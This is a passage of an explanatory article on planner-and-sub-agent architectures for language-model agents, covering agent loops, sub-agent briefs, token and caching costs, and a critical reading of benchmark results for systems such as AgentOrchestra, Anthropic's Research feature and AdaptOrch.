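# Planner and sub-agent systems for language-model agents: delegating tasks, limiting steps and sharing state

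## What is a planner-and-sub-agent system, and why divide the work?

A planner-and-sub-agent system is software in which one language model divides a request into smaller tasks, passes each task to another instance of a language model, and combines the results into one answer. Each instance has its own instructions, tools and working text. The design has become common in programming assistants, and the developer Simon Willison (2026) described it in March of that year as widely supported. Developers also use it for web research and for office tasks that involve websites and files.

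### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To open a web page or change a file it needs a program around it, the harness, which supplies its instructions, offers it tools (functions such as a web search or a command line) and carries out the calls it makes. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop. Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent:

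1. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a description of each tool, some facts about the working environment and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model asked for a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The model reads the whole prompt again, now longer, and again either answers or asks for a tool.
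5. The loop ends when the model writes a message that contains no tool call.

A step is one model call together with the tool calls it makes. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* and GitHub's documentation call this a "turn", but Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in which a model repairs failing software tests in four steps. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally writes a sentence saying that everything passes. Some harnesses, such as the one in *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026), end the loop either when the model stops calling tools or when the loop reaches a maximum number of steps. Researchers call the cycle ReAct, after a framework that *SemaClaw*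 (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises as repeated thought, action and observation.

A model's context is everything it reads at a given step. Developers measure context in tokens, the word fragments that a model splits text into, and every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. A main reason to use sub-agents is that text stays in the context from step to step unless the harness removes it. A model that opens a long web page at step 3, for example, reads that page again at steps 4, 5 and 6, whether or not the page is still relevant.

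The quality of the harness matters a good deal. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the software company LangChain raised task completion on the Terminal Bench 2.0 test from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness and keeping the same model.

### Planner, sub-agent, brief and report

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop asks what other shops in town charge to rent an electric bike, and whether the shop's own price is too low. Five competitors publish their prices. A sixth gives a quote only after the customer fills in a booking form on its website. The shop's rental records are in a spreadsheet.

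A single agent with a search tool, a browser and a spreadsheet tool could do all of this in one loop. In a planner-and-sub-agent system, the agent that receives the question is the planner, also called the orchestrator, lead agent, main agent or supervisor. It starts three sub-agents: a researcher to find the published prices, a browser agent to fill in the form, and an analyser to work out what the shop's customers have paid. AgentOrchestra, a research system from 2025, has much the same set of agents.

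Each sub-agent starts from a brief, in which the planner states the goal, the background, the limits and the form of the answer. In the researcher's brief, the planner might ask for the July day rate at five named shops, excluding ordinary bikes, in a table with a link for each price. The researcher then runs its own loop of searching and reading, perhaps for fifteen steps. When it stops, it might return a five-row table and a note that one price excludes insurance. The planner never reads the pages behind the table. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes the same division for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where each sub-agent has its own context window, instructions, tool access and permissions and returns only a summary.

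### Three ways to join agents

The planner calls the researcher like any other tool, sending it a brief and getting a report back. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this use of an agent as a tool with a handoff, in which another agent takes control and replies to the user. A customer-service system might have a triage agent that hands a caller over to a billing agent or a refund agent. A handoff would suit the bicycle shop poorly, because the owner would end up talking to a browser agent that has one competitor's quote and no knowledge of the spreadsheet. OpenAI advises deciding first which agent is responsible for the final answer, and starting with one agent whenever possible.

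Agents can also work as peers that message each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a version of this in Claude Code. A lead session still sets up the work, but its teammates claim tasks from a shared list and message each other directly. The feature is experimental and off by default, and it uses more tokens than sub-agents because each teammate is a separate Claude instance.

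In planner systems, the planner usually calls other agents as tools. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends a planner with sub-agents as the starting point for most uses because it handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination. However, all information has to pass through the planner, and details often get lost. If a sub-agent checking code for security finds a flaw in the login system that affects another sub-agent's review of the architecture, the planner has to notice the connection and pass it on. Actual products combine this form with others. Claude Code lets sub-agents message each other if the planner gave them names, and Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes workflows in which a script holds the plan and starts the sub-agents.

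Delegation through a manager and cooperation through a shared record are much older than language models. In the Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a computer with work to share announced the task on a network, collected bids from other machines and awarded the contract to one of them, which could subcontract parts of it in the same way. In blackboard systems of that period, such as the speech recogniser Hearsay-II, specialist programs read a common data store and added hypotheses to it when they could. Language models took on the manager's role in 2023, when HuggingGPT used ChatGPT to plan the sub-tasks, pick a specialist model for each from its description on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and write up the results. Those specialist models mostly did one thing, such as labelling an image, and did not run loops of their own. AutoGen, released the same year by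 Microsoft researchers and their collaborators, let developers build applications from agents that converse with one another.

### Reasons to delegate

According to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's guidance, several agents do better than one in three situations: when irrelevant material is piling up in the context, when the sub-tasks can run in parallel, and when specialisation improves the choice of tools or the focus on the task. In other situations, according to the same summary, the burden of coordination usually outweighs the benefits.

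Bulky material causes problems well before the context window is full. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning gets worse as old tool results and abandoned ideas accumulate, and they cite earlier findings that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long context. Willison noted in March 2026 that context limits generally stopped at around a million tokens, while benchmarks often showed better results below 200,000. A harness can shrink a full context by compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. But Zhu and colleagues warn that a summary can silently drop an early constraint, and later steps then build on the mistake. A sub-agent's report can also leave out something important, but the user's request and the planner's own decisions stay in the planner's context word for word.

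Dividing work among sub-agents saves time when they run in parallel. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* estimates that three sub-agents editing separate files finish in roughly the time one would take. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the model Kimi K2.5, reported in January 2026 that the model could direct up to 100 sub-agents and cut execution time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. Unless the developer or the planner arranges for sub-agents to run at once, they run one after another, and the user pays for several agents without getting an answer sooner. A single agent can also do some work in parallel, since Anthropic's harness can run several read-only tool calls from one step at the same time, but sub-agents can run whole chains of steps side by side. For example, the browser agent can work through the pages of the booking form while the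 researcher runs its own series of searches.

Giving a sub-agent a small set of tools also helps, because every tool definition takes up context at every step, whether or not the tool is used. In October 2025 Willison quoted the programmer Peter Steinberger, who found that one set of tools for the code-hosting site GitHub took up 23,000 tokens, down from almost 50,000 at launch. A sub-agent can do without most of those definitions. A short allowlist, the set of tools that an agent may call, also limits the damage an agent can do. The analyser, for example, has no browser, so it cannot submit a booking by accident. However, Anthropic warns that having many custom sub-agents makes automatic delegation less reliable. It also advises against delegating small tasks, edits to the same file, and chains in which each stage needs the full output of the one before.

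### The context arithmetic

Dividing the work can keep the planner's context small. Suppose the answer to a question is spread across twenty web pages of 5,000 tokens each. A single agent that reads them all ends up with 100,000 tokens of pages in its context. If four sub-agents read five pages each and each sends back a 500-token report, the planner ends up with 2,000 tokens of reports instead.

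The amount of reading also differs, because every step rereads the context. An agent that opens *n* pages of *p* tokens one at a time reads *p* tokens after the first page, 2*p* after the second, and so on, for a total of *p* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For twenty pages of 5,000 tokens, that is 5,000 × 210, or 1.05 million tokens. A sub-agent with five pages reads 5,000 × 15 = 75,000 tokens, so four of them read 300,000. Splitting the pages reduces the total because it grows roughly with the square of the number of pages each agent opens.

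These sums leave out the planner's reading and the instructions that every agent rereads. Neither changes the comparison much here. The simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window* opens with a 4,200-token system prompt. If every agent had a prompt that long, the single agent would read it 21 times (once before the first page arrives, then once after each page). The four sub-agents would read it six times each and the planner twice, for a total of 26 readings, or 21,000 more tokens than the single agent.

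The price gap is different because of prompt caching. A model provider can store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This suits the agent loop because the harness only adds text to the end of the prompt. Bolin explains that cache hits make the cost of running the model grow linearly over a conversation instead of quadratically. If the list of tools changes partway through, the prompts no longer match and the provider must process the text again.

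According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a million input tokens on its model Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 at the base rate, $10 when written to a five-minute cache, and $0.20 when read back. Both designs write the 100,000 tokens of pages to a cache once, for $1.00. The single agent then rereads 950,000 tokens for $0.19, and the four sub-agents reread 200,000 for $0.04.

| | One agent | Four sub-agents and a planner |
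|---|---|---|
| Tokens of pages or reports in the context of the agent that answers | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Cumulative input from the pages, in tokens | 1,050,000 | 300,000 |
| Price of that input without caching | $8.40 | $2.40 |
| Price of that input with caching | $1.19 | $1.04 |

Caching cuts the cost gap from $6.00 to 15 cents. Cache reads on Fable 5.2 are unusually cheap, at a fortieth of the base price. Anthropic charges a tenth for most of its other models, and at that rate the single agent would still cost about 50% more than the four sub-agents. Caching doesn't change the first row of the table, because the 100,000 tokens still fill the window and the model still has to find what it needs among them.

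The figure of 1.05 million also depends on opening one page per step. A single agent that opened five pages at a time would read 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and then 100,000 tokens. That total of 250,000 is less than the four sub-agents read at one page per step. If each sub-agent opened all five of its pages at once, the four would read 100,000 tokens in total.

Real multi-agent systems tend to use more tokens than single agents. Anthropic says they use three to ten times more for equivalent tasks, Blockchain News reports, because agents duplicate context, exchange coordination messages and summarize results for each other. In an earlier post, which Willison quotes, the company said its agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. The calculations above assume that four sub-agents divide up exactly the pages one agent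 would have read. In practice, two sub-agents may open the same page or follow leads that a single agent would have skipped. Anthropic concluded that the task has to be valuable enough to justify the extra tokens, but tests are still needed to show whether the answers improve.

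## How does a complete system take a request through to an answer?

Two systems with detailed public descriptions divide work among their sub-agents differently. AgentOrchestra, which researchers at Skywork AI and Nanyang Technological University published in June 2025 and revised in 2026, has one sub-agent for each kind of work, such as operating a browser or reading files. Anthropic's Research feature, which the company described in June 2025, runs several sub-agents of the same kind and gives each a different part of the question.

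### The agents in AgentOrchestra

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrchestra*, describe a planner and five sub-agents:

- The deep researcher turns a question into search queries, sends them to several search engines at once and merges the results. If the results don't answer the question, it writes new queries and searches again.
- The browser agent operates websites. It opens pages, scrolls, clicks and fills in forms, working either from the page's underlying code or by moving the mouse to a point on the screen.
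- The deep analyser handles files, including PDFs, images, audio, video and ZIP archives. It chooses a method for each file type, reads long texts in chunks and stops once it has the answer. It also takes maths and logic problems that come without a file.
- The tool generator looks for an existing tool that fits the task and writes a new one if it finds none. Other agents can then use the new tool.
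- The reporter combines findings into a document, merges duplicate references and renumbers them. The researcher, browser agent and analyser also use it to write up their own work.

The planner and four of the sub-agents run on a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025. The browser agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and another OpenAI model built to operate a computer screen. All the agents find each other and their tools through a shared registry, which is part of the Tool-Environment-Agent protocol.

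Before the tool generator registers a new tool, it checks that the code loads and has a name, a description and a function to call. That check would not catch a tool that runs without errors but returns the wrong number. During testing, the generator produced more than 50 tools, and the system reused about 30% of them in later tasks.

### The planner's cycle

The planner first works out what the user wants and under what constraints. It splits the goal into sub-tasks, assigns each one to a sub-agent or a tool, and acts on the results as they come back. It calls sub-agents through the same interface it uses for tools such as a Python interpreter.

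At every step the model must fill in a fixed form with its reasoning, one sentence on whether the last call succeeded, a short note for later steps, the next goal, and the tool calls to make. For a task with several stages, the planner also keeps a checklist in a file and marks off items as it completes them. It ends the run by calling a tool named "done", which its instructions require when the task is complete, when it reaches its last permitted step (the fiftieth, in the tests), or when it cannot continue.

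The plan can change after any report. In one example from the paper, the user supplies a recording in which a professor lists the recommended reading for a calculus exam, and asks for the page numbers in order. The analyser transcribes the recording and returns the numbers. The planner checks them against the request, decides the task is complete and stops without calling the other sub-agents. If a sub-agent fails, the planner reassesses the task and adjusts the plan. If the goal changes, the planner goes back to interpreting the request.

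The system goes through its whole cycle when a user asks how many thousand hours Eliud Kipchoge would need to run from the Earth to the Moon at its closest, if he could keep up his record marathon pace.

1. The planner writes a plan and calls the browser agent.
2. The browser agent finds two facts on Wikipedia: Kipchoge ran 2:01:09 in Berlin in September 2022, and the Moon's smallest distance from the Earth is 356,400 km.
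3. The planner passes these facts to the analyser. A marathon is 42.195 km, so the pace is about 20.9 km an hour and the journey takes about 17,055 hours. The analyser rounds this to 17 thousand.
4. The planner has the calculation and the facts checked again, and then answers "17".

This is one of the easier questions in the test set, and a single agent with a search tool and a calculator could answer it in much the same way. A harder example, in which the answer depends on figures in a PDF table, makes more use of the separate roles. The browser agent found and downloaded the file, the analyser read and checked the table, and the tool generator wrote code to handle that document's layout and do the calculation.

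Sub-agents also make mistakes that the planner may not notice. In another example, the user asked how many times the letter E appears in a phrase shown in a YouTube video. The browser agent found the phrase, "EPISODE SELECT", but counted six Es. The analyser then counted four, which is correct. The second agent helped, but perhaps because it ran on a better model. In the configuration the researchers tested, the analyser used Gemini 3 Flash and the browser agent used the older GPT-4.1.

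### What AgentOrchestra's results measure

Zhang and colleagues tested the system mainly on GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants. The questions have three levels of difficulty and require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. AgentOrchestra correctly answered 89.04% of the 301 test questions and 81.63% of those at the hardest level. It also correctly answered 93.33% of the 165 validation questions, which developers use while building a system.

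Simple tasks took about 30 seconds and 5,000 tokens, medium ones about 3 minutes and 25,000 tokens, and complex ones about 10 minutes and 100,000 tokens. The researchers acknowledge that switching between agents adds delay, but their efficiency analysis has no figures for a single agent on the same tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the time and token use comes from coordination.

The researchers tested what each sub-agent contributes by running an ablation, which compares versions of a system with different parts present. They started with the planner alone and added one agent at a time. The last two columns of the table below convert their percentages into numbers of questions.

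| Agents present | Score on the GAIA test set | Correct answers out of 301 | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 36.54% | 110 | |
| Researcher added | 57.14% | 172 | 62 |
| Browser agent added | 72.76% | 219 | 47 |
| Analyser added | 79.07% | 238 | 19 |
| Tool generator added | 89.04% | 268 | 30 |

The gains are large, but they do not show that a hierarchy of agents works better than one agent, because each added agent also brings new abilities. The researcher adds search engines, the browser agent adds a browser, and the analyser adds ways of reading audio and video. A system that cannot search the web will miss questions whose answers are on the web, however it organises its work. Each sub-agent also makes its own model calls, so the later rows probably used more computation.

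Separating the two effects would require running a single agent on the same model with the search engines, the browser, the file readers and the ability to write tools. None of the five rows covers this setup. The order of the rows also affects the numbers. The researcher and the browser agent can both find facts on the web, so some of the 62 questions credited to the researcher might have been credited to the browser agent if it had come first.

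The score in the last row, 89.04%, may also reflect self-revision. AgentOrchestra has two versions, one fixed and one that reviews its attempts and then revises its prompts, tools and solutions. The paper reports the same 89.04% for the self-revising version. On the validation set, self-revision raised the score from 89.70% to 93.33%. If the earlier rows used the fixed version, some of the ten points credited to the tool generator come from self-revision. Self-revision also helped when the analyser worked alone, without delegation, raising its score with Gemini 3 Flash on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 83.33% to 93.33%.

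Comparisons with rival systems don't show how much delegation helps either. The two best earlier systems in the validation results, agent-2030 and Alita, each scored 87.27%, against 89.70% for the fixed version of AgentOrchestra, a difference of four answers out of 165. Most of the rivals also date from 2024 and 2025, before Gemini 3 Flash came out, so the newer model may explain much of the lead. *AOrchestra* (2026), which describes a different system with a similar name, compares frameworks using the same model. With Gemini 3 Flash, its system scored 80.00% on GAIA and the OpenHands framework scored 66.06%. But the two frameworks can differ in much more than how they delegate.

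Two other projects did start from a single agent. In *OxyGent* (2026), a single agent scored 36.21% on GAIA, a multi-agent version scored 42.19%, and adding planning raised the score to 52.16%, so planning added more than the extra agents did. *MiroFlow* (2026) has the most direct comparison. It used GPT-5 to compare a system that passed sub-tasks to specialised sub-agents with a single agent that handled all of them itself in a longer context. The single agent scored slightly higher on the GAIA validation set, at 74.8% against 71.9%. AgentOrchestra's high score on the same benchmark is therefore weak evidence that GAIA questions need a team of agents.

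### Anthropic's Research feature

Anthropic introduced Research in *Claude takes research to new places* as a feature that searches both the web and the user's own work material. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, follows a query through it:

1. The planner works out an approach and saves its plan outside its context.
2. It starts several sub-agents at once, usually three to five, and gives each a brief.
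3. Each sub-agent searches, judges what it has found, looks for gaps and searches again. It can run three or more tools at the same time.
4. The planner combines the reports. If something is missing, it starts more sub-agents or changes its approach.
5. Once it has enough, the planner writes the answer.
6. A citation agent adds the sources, and the user receives the result.

The planner saves its plan because the harness cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, and without the plan, the planner would have no record of which parts of the question it had assigned. Anthropic's system also saves checkpoints, so if a tool or server fails partway through a run, the system can resume from a checkpoint rather than repeat the finished work.

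Anthropic's early agents ran searches one at a time. Running sub-agents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. The planner still had to wait for every sub-agent in a group to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole system. While it waited, it could not redirect a sub-agent that had gone off course, and the sub-agents could not coordinate with each other. Anthropic expected that letting agents work without these pauses would eventually be worthwhile, even though it would make it harder to combine results and keep errors from spreading.

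### What goes into a brief

According to Anthropic, each sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries for its task. The company learned this after short briefs failed. For example, when the planner asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

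Anthropic published its agents' prompts alongside the post. *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的* (ArthurChiao, 2025), a Chinese translation of the post, reprints them in English. The planner's prompt includes an example brief on the same subject as the one that failed. The brief covers the state of the semiconductor supply chain in 2025 and names places to start, such as the quarterly reports of TSMC, Samsung and Intel and the websites of government chip programmes. It ranks original sources above news aggregators and lists the points to cover, including current bottlenecks, planned factories and forecasts of when supply will meet demand. The result must be a dense, factual report with dates and figures. A sub-agent given this brief would have little reason to research 2021.

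The prompt also instructs the planner to identify the type of question before delegating. The causes of the 2008 financial crisis are a single topic that benefits from several perspectives, so the sub-agents might investigate economic, regulatory and behavioural explanations. A comparison of three Nordic economies splits into three separate research tasks. Finding the population of Tokyo needs only one sub-agent. When other sub-tasks depend on the result of one sub-task, the planner should run that one first. To compare tax systems across the European Union, for example, it first sends a sub-agent to get the current list of member countries, then starts four more, one for each region.

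### Matching effort to difficulty

Models are poor at judging how much work a question needs. Anthropic reports that early versions of the system started 50 sub-agents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. The company then added rules about effort to the prompts. Finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison may need two to four sub-agents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten sub-agents. Under these rules, the bicycle shop owner's comparison of prices at six competitors would get two to four sub-agents.

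The planner's prompt, as ArthurChiao reprints it, has a slightly different scale with an example for each level:

| Difficulty | Sub-agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | This year's tax deadline |
| Standard | 2–3 | A comparison of the top three cloud providers, with one sub-agent for each |
| Medium | 3–5 | The effect of AI on healthcare, divided into four aspects |
| High | 5–10, with a maximum of 20 | Birthplaces and ages of the Fortune 500 chief executives, with 50 people for each of ten sub-agents |

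According to the prompt, every additional sub-agent adds overhead. If a task seems to need more than 20, the planner should normally reorganise the work into fewer, larger pieces. It should also stop the research once it has a good enough answer, even if it could keep looking. The instructions conflict on very small tasks, because the planner should do trivial work itself but must always start at least one sub-agent, even for a simple question.

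Each sub-agent also sets itself a budget of under 5 tool calls for a simple task, about 10 for a hard one and up to 15 for a very difficult one. At 15 calls it should stop searching and write its report, and if it goes over 20 the system terminates it. Another part of the sub-agent's prompt sets a minimum of 5 calls and advises against more than 10. A sub-agent that follows this advice could stop well before using its full budget for a very difficult task.

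### Sources and citations

The planner writes the answer without citations. The citation agent then receives the finished text and the source documents, and adds a citation wherever a document directly supports a claim. It must not change anything else, including the spaces. To check this, the system removes the citations, compares the text with the original and rejects the result if the two differ.

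This check stops the citation agent from introducing errors into the answer, but it also prevents the agent from correcting them. If the agent finds a claim that none of the documents support, it can only leave that claim without a citation. The system therefore depends on the sub-agents to report reliable facts. Their prompt includes instructions to flag speculation, marketing language and unnamed sources, and to pass conflicting information to the planner if they cannot resolve it.

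Anthropic used a language model to grade the system's answers for accuracy, citations, completeness, quality of sources and sensible use of tools. Human testers found that early agents kept choosing websites written to rank highly in search engines over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. The automated tests had missed this problem. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts, which helped fix it.

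### What Anthropic's 90.2% measures

Anthropic compared the multi-agent system with a single agent on an internal set of research tasks. The planner and the single agent ran on Claude Opus 4, and the sub-agents ran on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are from May 2025. The multi-agent system did 90.2% better. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The multi-agent system divided the list among its sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

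Willison wrote that Anthropic's account had changed his mind about running several prompts in parallel. He had doubted it was worth the complication when one good prompt would usually do. But the 90.2% is a relative improvement, and Anthropic did not publish the scores behind it. It could be a rise from 30% to 57%, or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic also says the system does especially well on questions with many independent parts, like the one about board members. If the internal test has a large share of these, the gain on an ordinary mix of questions would be smaller.

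The multi-agent system probably also used more computation. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system uses 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system would use nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic thinks such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem", based on an analysis of BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Together with the number of tool calls and the choice of model, it explained 95%.

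The 80% figure makes it likely that extra tokens explain much of the 90.2% gain, but it doesn't measure their share of that gain, because it is a correlation from a different test. A fairer test would give the single agent the same number of tokens, perhaps by letting it summarise its context and continue. Anthropic's post reports no such test. Even then, the single agent might do worse because its context is crowded.

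In *MiroFlow*, which ran both designs within one framework, the multi-agent version scored 68.3% on a sample of BrowseComp, compared with 63.9% for the other. This relative improvement of about 7% is far below Anthropic's figure, although the model and the questions were different.

Anthropic also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

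## How does the planner choose the sub-tasks and who does them?

A planner has to decide how to divide the task and which agent gets each piece. In the bicycle shop example, it might divide the work sensibly but send the booking form to an agent without a browser. Or it might pick suitable agents but ask the analyser to compare prices before the researcher has found them.

### Choosing an agent by its description

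In the simplest method, the planner chooses an agent from written profiles. The harness puts a few lines about each agent into the planner's context, and the planner names one agent in its tool call. No separate program checks whether that agent suits the work, so the choice depends heavily on how the developer words the profiles.

Overlapping profiles can lead the planner to the wrong agent. Suppose the researcher's profile is "finds information on the web" and the browser agent's is "visits websites and retrieves information". Either agent seems suited to finding out what the sixth shop charges. If the planner picks the researcher, it will open the shop's page, find no price and report that the shop doesn't publish one. The report is accurate, so the planner may accept it and leave the shop out of the comparison. Better profiles would state that the researcher reads pages but can't fill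 in forms, and that the browser agent can fill them in but is slow, so the planner should use it only when a page needs clicking or typing.

A profile can also include an agent's price. The planner in *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reads each agent's abilities, tools and cost before it assigns work. In tests, it chose between two unnamed agents, one cheaper and the other stronger. During training, the cheaper agent's share of the planner's calls rose from 59% to 75% on the maths problems of MATH500 and from 62% to 77% on GAIA, but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks.

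A planner that has learned to choose among one set of agents may do worse with another. When Liu and colleagues added a third agent or put more detail about abilities in each agent's profile, their own planner's scores improved, but those of MasRouter, an earlier trained system, fell by 7.8 to 9.0 points. Misrouting is a likely explanation for the drop, but it is not proven, because these are final scores, not counts of wrong choices.

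### Routing down a tree

A system with many tools can arrange them as a tree, in which the planner sees only the sub-agents and each sub-agent sees only its own tools. With 60 tools, a single agent chooses among all 60 at every step. If the tools are split evenly among six sub-agents, the planner chooses among six profiles, and the sub-agent it picks chooses among ten tools. Each choice is easier, and a sub-agent rereads ten tool definitions at every step instead of 60.

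However, errors at the two levels compound. If the planner picks the right sub-agent 95% of the time and the sub-agent picks the right tool 99% of the time, both choices are right 94% of the time. A single agent that picked the right tool from the full list 97% of the time would do better. Longer sub-tasks favor delegation, because the planner chooses a sub-agent once and the sub-agent then makes many calls. The table below uses the same illustrative rates.

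| Tool calls in the sub-task | All choices right: one agent with 60 tools | All choices right: planner, then a sub-agent with 10 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 85.9% |

An agent that calls the wrong tool can often see from the result that something is off and try another, although the calculation treats every wrong choice as fatal. A sub-agent that was wrongly assigned a sub-task can't recover this way, because the right tool isn't on its list. It can only report that it failed or do the job badly with the tools it has. Sub-agents therefore need to tell the planner plainly when a tool was missing.

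*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents EarthAgent, a version of this design that analyses satellite images with three layers of specialised sub-agents. The bottom layer fetches and corrects images, the middle extracts information such as land use or changes between two dates, and the top interprets the findings for a field such as farming or disaster response.

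EarthAgent selects sub-agents from the top down and runs them from the bottom up. For a question about earthquake damage, a model might first select the disaster specialist, then a change detector from the middle layer, and then an agent to fetch the images. The images then pass up through the layers until the specialist writes the answer. This order prevents the system from analysing images before it has corrected them. But each selection depends on the ones above it, so if the model picks the wrong specialist, it may also select the wrong data.

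Li and colleagues report that EarthAgent did better than several established single-agent and multi-agent designs on GeoPlan-bench, their own benchmark, which grades the choice and order of tools. To write the questions, they had a model draw a graph of which tools depend on which, took paths through the graph, and had a model invent a question that each path would answer. This method probably favours EarthAgent, because its layers come from the same kind of graph.

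### Dependency graphs

Neither a list of profiles nor a tree tells the planner which sub-tasks can run at the same time. A dependency graph does. The planner writes down what each sub-task needs, and the harness starts a sub-task as soon as its inputs exist. Suppose the bicycle shop's owner hasn't said who the competitors are. The planner might divide the work like this:

- **A.** The researcher lists the shops in town that rent electric bikes. This needs no earlier result.
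- **B.** The researcher collects the published prices. This needs A.
- **C.** The browser agent gets a quote from any shop that doesn't publish its price. This needs A.
- **D.** The analyser works out what the owner's customers have paid. This needs no earlier result.
- **E.** The analyser compares the prices. This needs B, C and D.

In this graph, arrows run from A to B and C, and from B, C and D to E. A and D start immediately. B and C start when A finishes, even if D is still running, and E starts once B, C and D have all finished. The arrows must not form a loop, because no sub-task in the loop could start.

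In *E3-ORCH*, the planner works on one milestone at a time. A milestone is an intermediate goal that the system can check on its own, such as a complete list of competitors' prices. For each milestone, the planner draws a graph of sub-tasks, assigns an agent to each, and receives the combined results. It then either sets another milestone or answers the user. A complete plan made at the start could quickly go out of date. For example, if an agent finds three shops that give quotes only through a form, the planner may need three browser agents instead of one.

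Liu and colleagues found that their system ran between 16.7% and 40.4% of its sub-agent calls in parallel, depending on the benchmark. The systems they compared it with ran none in parallel.

Yu (2026), in *AdaptOrch*, uses the graph differently, to choose one of four ways of organising the whole task. A model divides the task and rates each arrow for how much the later sub-task depends on the earlier one: 0 for not at all, 0.3 for weakly, 0.7 for strongly and 1 for critically. A short program then applies these rules in order:

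1. If there are no arrows, run everything in parallel.
2. If no two sub-tasks could ever run at the same time, run them one after another.
3. If the average rating is above 0.6 and there are more than five sub-tasks, put a lead agent in charge.
4. If more than half the sub-tasks could run at the same time and the average rating is 0.6 or less, run everything in parallel.
5. Otherwise, sort the sub-tasks into stages, and run each stage in parallel after the previous one has finished.

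In the bicycle shop's graph, three of the five sub-tasks (B, C and D) could run at the same time. If the model rates all five arrows as strong, the average is 0.7 and the last rule applies, so A and D run first, then B and C, then E. This can be slower than starting each sub-task as soon as its inputs exist, because B and C have to wait for D as well as A.

Averaging the ratings can also hide a dependency. Suppose the owner has already named most of the competitors, so the model rates the two arrows from A as weak. The average falls to 0.54, and the fourth rule applies. AdaptOrch would then start all five sub-tasks at once, including the comparison, which would have no prices to compare. If the outputs conflict and a further model call doesn't resolve the conflict, the system adds 0.2 to the average and chooses again. In this case, it would then run the sub-tasks in stages. But it detects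 conflicts by measuring how similar the outputs are in meaning, and Yu acknowledges that similarity doesn't guarantee logical consistency.

AdaptOrch does little to match agents to sub-tasks. When it runs sub-tasks in parallel, it assigns them to the available models in rotation. Yu tested it with five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents).

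| | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 42.8 | 46.2 | 68.3 |
| Sub-tasks always in parallel | 47.3 | 44.1 | 72.8 |
| Sub-tasks always in sequence | 45.6 | 50.3 | 69.1 |
| One model voting over several attempts | 51.5 | 52.3 | 75.5 |
| AdaptOrch | 52.6 | 53.1 | 76.4 |

The abstract reports a 12–23% improvement over fixed arrangements, but those percentages match the gain over the best single model. AdaptOrch scored 2.8 to 5.3 points higher than the better of the two fixed arrangements in the table. These comparisons don't hold the model constant either, because the sequential version used GPT-4o-mini alone and the parallel version rotated among three models. An ablation is a better test of the routing rules. When Yu made AdaptOrch use stages for every task, its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 52.6 to 49.8. Joining the outputs without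 the merging step lowered the score more, by 5.5 points.

The voting system scored within about one point of AdaptOrch on all three benchmarks, using one model and a similar number of tokens. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points, so AdaptOrch's lead is small. Most of its advantage over a single model may therefore come from the extra computation. But the choice of arrangement matters on some tasks. On GPQA Diamond, running everything in parallel scored lower than not dividing the work.

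Yu also reports that the program picked the best arrangement for 81.2% of tasks, but this figure is hard to rely on because the table behind it is inconsistent with the main results. The program chose stages for about one task in seven in that table, but for 62% of SWE-bench tasks and 71% of HotpotQA questions in the main results.

### Making a sub-agent to order

A planner can also specify a new sub-agent for each piece of work instead of choosing one that a developer set up in advance. In *AOrchestra*, the specification has four parts:

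- **Instruction:** the goal and what counts as success.
- **Context:** the earlier findings that the sub-agent needs.
- **Tools:** the allowlist for this sub-task.
- **Model:** the language model that will run the sub-agent.

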